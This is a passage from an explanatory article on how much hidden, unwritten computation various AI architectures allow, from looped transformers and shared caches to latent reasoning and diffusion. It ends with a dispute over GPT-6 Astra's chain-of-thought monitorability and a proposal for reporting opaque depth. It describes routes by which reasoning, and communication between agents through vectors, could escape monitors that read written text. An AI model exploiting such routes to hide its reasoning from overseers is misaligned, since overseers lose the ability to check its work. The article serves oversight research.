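| Coconut | From the top layer back to the first, in place of a token | Number of latent steps |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | From the top layer back to the first, alongside a token | Number of tokens |
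| Looped transformer | Through the same layers again at the same token | Number of loops |
| Looped transformer with a shared cache | From a late loop to an early loop at the next token | Number of tokens |
| DiffusionGemma | From one revision of a text block to the next | Number of revisions, if the vectors are opaque |

### Recurrent layers in hybrid models

Hybrid models combine attention with recurrent layers such as Mamba or DeltaNet. Kimi-K3 owes its unusual depth to DeltaNet layers. In simplified form, a layer of this kind updates its state h at every token:

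h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + b_t

The layer computes the matrix A_t and the vector b_t from its input activations at token t. The state passes to the same layer at the next token and never to a lower layer, so the token is still the only output fed back to the first layer.

Stepping through the tokens one at a time takes as many sequential updates as in an older recurrent network. But these updates only multiply and add, so a program can merge two of them before it knows the state:

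h_2 = A_2 A_1 h_0 + (A_2 b_1 + b_2)

This is the pairwise trick from the five cups, with each swap written as a matrix that exchanges two entries of a vector. (Not every recurrent layer allows such a matrix.) Sheffield and colleagues therefore count Mamba models as only moderately deeper than comparable transformers, with an overhead that grows with the logarithm of the text length. The overhead is somewhat larger for DeltaNet. The count stays the same even if the software runs the layer token by token, because opaque depth depends on the shallowest circuit that gives the same result.

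This argument fails for nonlinear updates, which generally have no short merged form. Aviss (2026), in *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2*, adds a nonlinear recurrence to every layer of a transformer and passes its state along the whole text. Opaque depth should grow with the number of tokens here, as it does in the recurrent networks that transformers replaced.

### Continuous thoughts

Coconut, which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets a model reason in vectors. After reading the question, the model feeds its final hidden vector back into the first layer as the next input instead of writing a token. It repeats this several times, then answers in words. In the cup task, one such vector could represent CBADE, the next CBEDA and the next CDEBA. The model would go through the same steps as in a written chain, but none of them would appear in the text. Opaque depth is then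 the number of latent steps times the depth of one pass.

Unlike a written chain, the vectors also aren't tied to ordinary language. They can take values that no token has, and training backpropagates through them to make each one more useful to the next step.

That training is difficult because nobody knows what the right vector for an intermediate step looks like, so it has to work back from the answer through every latent step in turn. Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, ran Coconut's published code on small Qwen models and compared it with other methods, including their own, Thinking States.

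| Method | GSM8K (math word problems) | Questions that link two facts | Speed on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 60.5% | 54.8% | 1× |
| Thinking States | 42.2% | 54.9% | 2.7× |
| Direct answer | 34.1% | 33.5% | 5.6× |
| Coconut | 32.7% | 33.7% | 3.1× |

Coconut did no better here than answering directly, although its opaque depth was several times greater. A competing team ran it with mostly default settings, so these figures may understate its performance. Still, they show that a model given a route for latent reasoning won't necessarily learn to use it.

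### Written thoughts turned into a vector

Thinking States also feeds a vector back, but makes it out of words. The model reads its input in short chunks, and for each chunk it goes through these steps:

1. It adds the current state S_i, a set of vectors, to the chunk's activations near the bottom of the network.
2. It runs the chunk through most of its layers.
3. A small one-layer transformer reads the result and writes a thought in ordinary language, or nothing if there is nothing to work out.
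4. Another small network compresses the thought into the next state, S_(i+1).

Suppose a text says that a coin shows heads, then Alice turns it over, then Bob turns it over. The model produces the thought "tails" after reading about Alice and "heads" after reading about Bob. The thoughts never enter the main model's context, so they don't lengthen the text it attends to.

Amos and colleagues avoid the slow backward pass by supplying the correct thoughts during training. A program or a stronger model first marks the place in each question where a step becomes possible. The correct states are then available for all chunks at once, so the model can learn from them in parallel.

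Thinking States handled longer inputs far better than a written chain of thought did on parity. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 500 million parameters on up to 10 flips and tested it on 10 to 100. It got 98.4% right with Thinking States, 12.4% with a written chain and 54.7% with a direct answer. Guessing would give 50%, so the written chains probably often ended without a valid answer. Tracking several numerical variables was harder. After training on up to 10 operations, Thinking States reached only 33.8% and written chains 6.8%. Training on up to 40 operations raised these scores to 97.7% and 87.8%.

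The state depends only on the words of the thought, so a log of the thoughts captures everything that returns to the lower layers. The training examples also teach the model to use those words in their usual sense. Thinking States therefore has the form of a recurrent network with a readable step in the loop. However, someone has to provide the thoughts for training, which is easy for coin flips and much harder for open-ended problems.

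### The full-bandwidth transformer

Wang and colleagues keep the sampled token and send the top-layer vector back with it. If e_t is the new token's vector and h_(t-1) is the last top-layer vector, the next input is

u_t = (W_H h_(t-1)) ⊙ σ(W_G e_t)

where W_H and W_G are learned matrices, σ turns each entry into a number between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The hidden vector supplies the content, and the token determines how much of each entry gets through. This adds less than 1% to the cost of generating a token.

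The paper stresses that the feedback adds no asymptotic depth to generation, while Sheffield and colleagues treat the design as a leading example of high opaque depth. The two claims use different measures of depth. A model with L layers takes about T × L sequential steps to write T tokens, with or without feedback, but only feedback lets a path of that length run entirely through hidden vectors.

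Wang and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. They processed all the tokens in each training text in parallel, over up to three passes, to avoid processing them one at a time. Each pass took its hidden vectors from the one before. After instruction tuning, their best model scored 68.1% on GSM8K with the feedback switched off and 70.7% with it on. A second pass over the question raised this to 73.1%. An ordinary transformer trained on a trillion tokens scored 70.1%.

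Feedback often shortened the written reasoning before instruction tuning and without worked examples in the prompt. The effect was weaker after instruction tuning or with worked examples. Wang and colleagues suspect that the example solutions, which came from ordinary models, taught the model to write everything out again.

With this design, a single parallel pass over the tokens can no longer rebuild the cache exactly, because each vector depends on the one before. The complete text still determines the state, as the input to an older recurrent network does, but recovering that state exactly takes one sequential step per generated token.

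In practice, three parallel passes nearly reproduced the original keys and values. On four math solutions averaging 420 tokens, the rebuilt keys and values differed from the originals by about 1.2%, and the most probable next token was the same at 99.88% of positions. Numerical differences between parallel and sequential processing alone caused a difference of about 1%.

Three passes have only three times the depth of one, so they couldn't have reproduced a hidden calculation that ran through hundreds of tokens. In these four solutions, the model apparently used its feedback for short-range refinements and hardly ever to carry a calculation across many tokens. This may be because training never used more than three passes. A model trained with longer feedback, or with rewards for correct answers, could behave differently, and the same reconstruction test would help show whether it does.

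### Looped transformers

A looped transformer gains depth by running the same layers several times before it writes a token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained such a model, called Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens. Its eight layers form three blocks. Two layers, P, turn the text x into vectors e. Four layers, R, form the loop, and the last two, C, produce the next token's probabilities p:

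e = P(x)
s_i = R(e, s_(i-1)) for i = 1, ..., r
p = C(s_r)

The starting state s_0 is random, and each loop receives e again so that the state keeps depending on the text. With 32 loops, the eight layers act like 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

The number of loops varied randomly during training, with an average of 32, so the model can run with few loops or many without retraining. Geiping and colleagues found that mathematical word problems benefited from more loops than simple science questions did. When they stopped the model as soon as another loop hardly changed its prediction, it used an average of 3.5 more loops on questions about moral scenarios than on high school mathematics.

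Since the last block has learned to work with the state after any number of loops, an observer could decode each intermediate state into a prediction for the next token. This would show where the prediction changes but not why. Geiping and colleagues also plotted the states. The states settled at a fixed point for many tokens but kept circling for others, such as the "3" in a problem about an omelette with three eggs. The plots show regular behavior but not what the states represent, so they don't provide a transition rule that a reader could check.

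If each loop reads only what the same loop wrote at earlier tokens, results can move to later loops but never back to earlier ones, so opaque depth grows with the number of loops, not the number of tokens. Looping 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as 120 ordinary layers, so a looped model isn't necessarily deeper than others. But adding loops is much easier than adding layers. Sheffield and colleagues point out that even doubling depth through loops would equal several years of the growth they expect from ordinary scaling.

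### Trading written steps for loops

How much writing loops can replace is the subject of a theorem in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*. In this looped version of Li and Wang's queue-based simulation of a Turing machine, each loop carries out one step, and the model writes a token only after L loops. For a machine that takes t(n) steps and uses s(n) memory, this requires on the order of

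t(n) · s(n)^(1/k) / L

tokens and a context window of s(n)/L. Here k is a fixed number that sets how many queues, and therefore attention heads, the model has. Both figures are L times smaller than without loops, while the total number of simulated steps stays the same.

With four loops, for example, the model might read a token that gives the machine's state after step 20. The loops carry out steps 21 to 24, and the model writes the state after step 24. The states after steps 21, 22 and 23 exist only as activations.

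The difficult part is fetching old results, because a loop can read only what the same loop stored at earlier tokens. Suppose the model runs four loops per token, and a queue returns each symbol eight steps after the machine put it in. Eight steps span exactly two tokens, so the same loop stored the symbol two tokens back and can read it. If the delay were nine steps, a different loop would have stored the symbol, and the current loop couldn't read it. The proof therefore chooses queue lengths that make the delay a multiple of the number of loops.

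In the cup task, a model of this kind would write the order after every fourth swap. A reader who knows how swaps work could fill in the missing lines, but someone trying to discover the rule from the text would find it much harder, because each line would be four swaps after the last.

The construction assumes that the input is already in the cache, correctly distributed over the loops. The paper doesn't prove that reading a prompt in the normal way would produce this arrangement. It conjectures that a large L makes the computation hard to learn, since predicting the next token gives the model no direct feedback on the unwritten steps. It doesn't test this conjecture or its other suggestions about real models.

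### Sharing a cache across loops

Looping takes a lot of memory. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains that a standard cache stores separate keys and values for every loop, so 32 loops need 32 times as much space for the looped layers as one. Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn can work with less. They gave each token a fixed number of slots, k, and had loop i read and write slot i mod k (the remainder when i is divided by k). With 16 slots, for example, loop 17 overwrites what loop 1 stored.

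This opens a route back to the early loops. Suppose the model runs 32 loops per token with 16 slots:

| Token | Loop | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | Stores its result in slot 1 |
| 2 | 1 | Reads slot 1 and so receives the result of loop 17 |
| 2 | 17 | Stores a result that includes 16 more loops of work |
| 3 | 1 | Reads that result |

The path gains 16 loops with every token. Over 1,000 tokens that is about 16,000 loops, or 64,000 layers, although no token goes through more than 32 loops. A limit on the number of loops per token therefore doesn't limit the hidden computation of the whole run. Sheffield and colleagues conclude that opaque depth in this variant grows linearly with the number of tokens. Even if the text consisted only of dots, the cup order could pass from one dot to the next and go through the early loops again each time.

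Two other shortcuts that Geiping and colleagues tried could have a similar effect. When a token stops looping early, later tokens read its deepest cache entry. If even their first loops read that entry, those loops receive results from the earlier token's late loops. The model can also start a token's loop from the previous token's final state instead of a random one, which saved one or two loops on average. However, Huginn's states usually followed much the same course wherever they started, so the starting state usually can't carry much information forward.

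Huginn probably didn't use the shared cache for long hidden calculations either. The researchers turned sharing on only after training, so the model had no chance to learn to use it. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, Huginn scored 5.86 with four shared slots and 5.63 with the full cache, so sharing did not lower its score. A model trained with sharing from the start might learn to use the shared cache for such calculations.

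### Revising a block of text

DiffusionGemma generates text by repeatedly revising a block of tokens. It starts with random tokens and predicts the token at every position at once, with attention running in both directions. It then keeps its confident predictions, replaces the rest with random tokens and predicts again. Each revision also passes on a vector for every position, which is the average of the token vectors weighted by their predicted probabilities. If the model gives "Paris" 60% and "Lyon" 40%, the vector combines both in those proportions, though at most one of them appears at that position in the text.

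The two estimates of this model's depth are 1.1 and 28.6 times that of its Gemma 4 counterpart. The higher estimate treats these vectors as opaque and assumes 48 revisions. According to Engels and colleagues, the model normally stops after 12 to 16, so its usual depth is about a third of that estimate. Depth also doesn't accumulate from block to block, because each new block starts from the finished text without the old vectors.

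Besides limiting each vector to eight tokens, the researchers tried keeping only tokens with a probability above 3%, and again performance did not drop. They checked whether the kept tokens were meaningful in the model's answers to 800 prompts from real users. With the 3% threshold, most kept tokens were the same as the final token at that position or a nearby one, or similar in meaning. The eight-token version contained many arbitrary tokens, because all eight places must be filled even when one token has nearly all the probability.

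So the vectors mostly hold drafts of the final text, which supports the lower figure for this model. Engels and colleagues warn that this result depends on how Google designed and trained the model, and that extensive reinforcement learning on outcomes might make the vectors less readable. Readable drafts also don't show how the model gets from one draft to the next. Every position can change in every revision, and a later word can influence an earlier one.

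### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had built GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, with an architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. The Information compared the technique to Huginn's loops and wrote that OpenAI was limiting its use to keep the chain of thought legible. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of Sheffield's co-authors, as saying the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". "Neuralese" is an informal name for reasoning in vectors. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, still described the architecture as a rumor a week after The Information's report.

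OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that "the depth of the computation graph" of its frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that Pachocki said the company is committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable. Pachocki also said that monitorability is fragile and getting worse, for reasons that don't depend on architecture. Sheffield and colleagues read Astra's system card, which OpenAI published on September 3, as showing that the model's chain of thought is substantially less monitorable than those of earlier OpenAI models.

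Pachocki's statement would exclude a model with dozens of extra loops per token. But GPT-4 may have been deeper than the models between it and Astra, so Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. They consider the public evidence consistent with greater depth contributing to the loss of monitorability, but say the cause is unclear. The statement also doesn't exclude a cache shared across loops if "computation graph" refers to a single token, since such a cache would leave the depth per token unchanged.

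In September, a forum user published an independent test that tried to address the question using only the models' behavior. The prompt listed many updates to four variables, such as b = b − d, and the model had to give one variable's final value without writing out any reasoning. Each line ended with an unfinished note about the variable's new value, which gave the model a place to work it out. Astra could handle lists about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, could, and seven times as long as GPT-4 could, before its success rate fell to 50%.

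The author then noticed that on some long but simple lists, Astra could predict the result without doing all the steps. Multiplication and division make some results much more likely than others, so a model can use statistical tricks. Two new versions avoided this, one using only swaps and the other using addition, subtraction and a bitwise operation. All models scored lower, but Astra still led by a factor of about three. The author couldn't test Anthropic's newest models because the provider blocked the requests.

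The test shows that Astra is unusually good at calculating without writing out the steps, but not why. A model can combine swaps in pairs, so handling a long list doesn't prove that it performed a long chain of steps, and a better-trained model may use the same depth more efficiently. A shared cache is also a doubtful explanation for this result. The whole calculation was in the prompt, which software normally processes in large batches. All tokens in a batch go through the first loop before any of them reaches the second, so a later loop can't feed an earlier one within the same batch. The shared cache would matter mainly for tokens that the model generates one at a time.

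OpenAI could settle much of this without publishing its design. In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research proposes that companies report the opaque serial depth of all general-purpose models, including internal prototypes, that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Outside experts would verify the figures, possibly through employee interviews and a whistleblower channel, without having to see the architecture. Companies would also report whether agents exchange vectors or parts of their caches, since agents could communicate a great deal this way while adding little to the measured depth.
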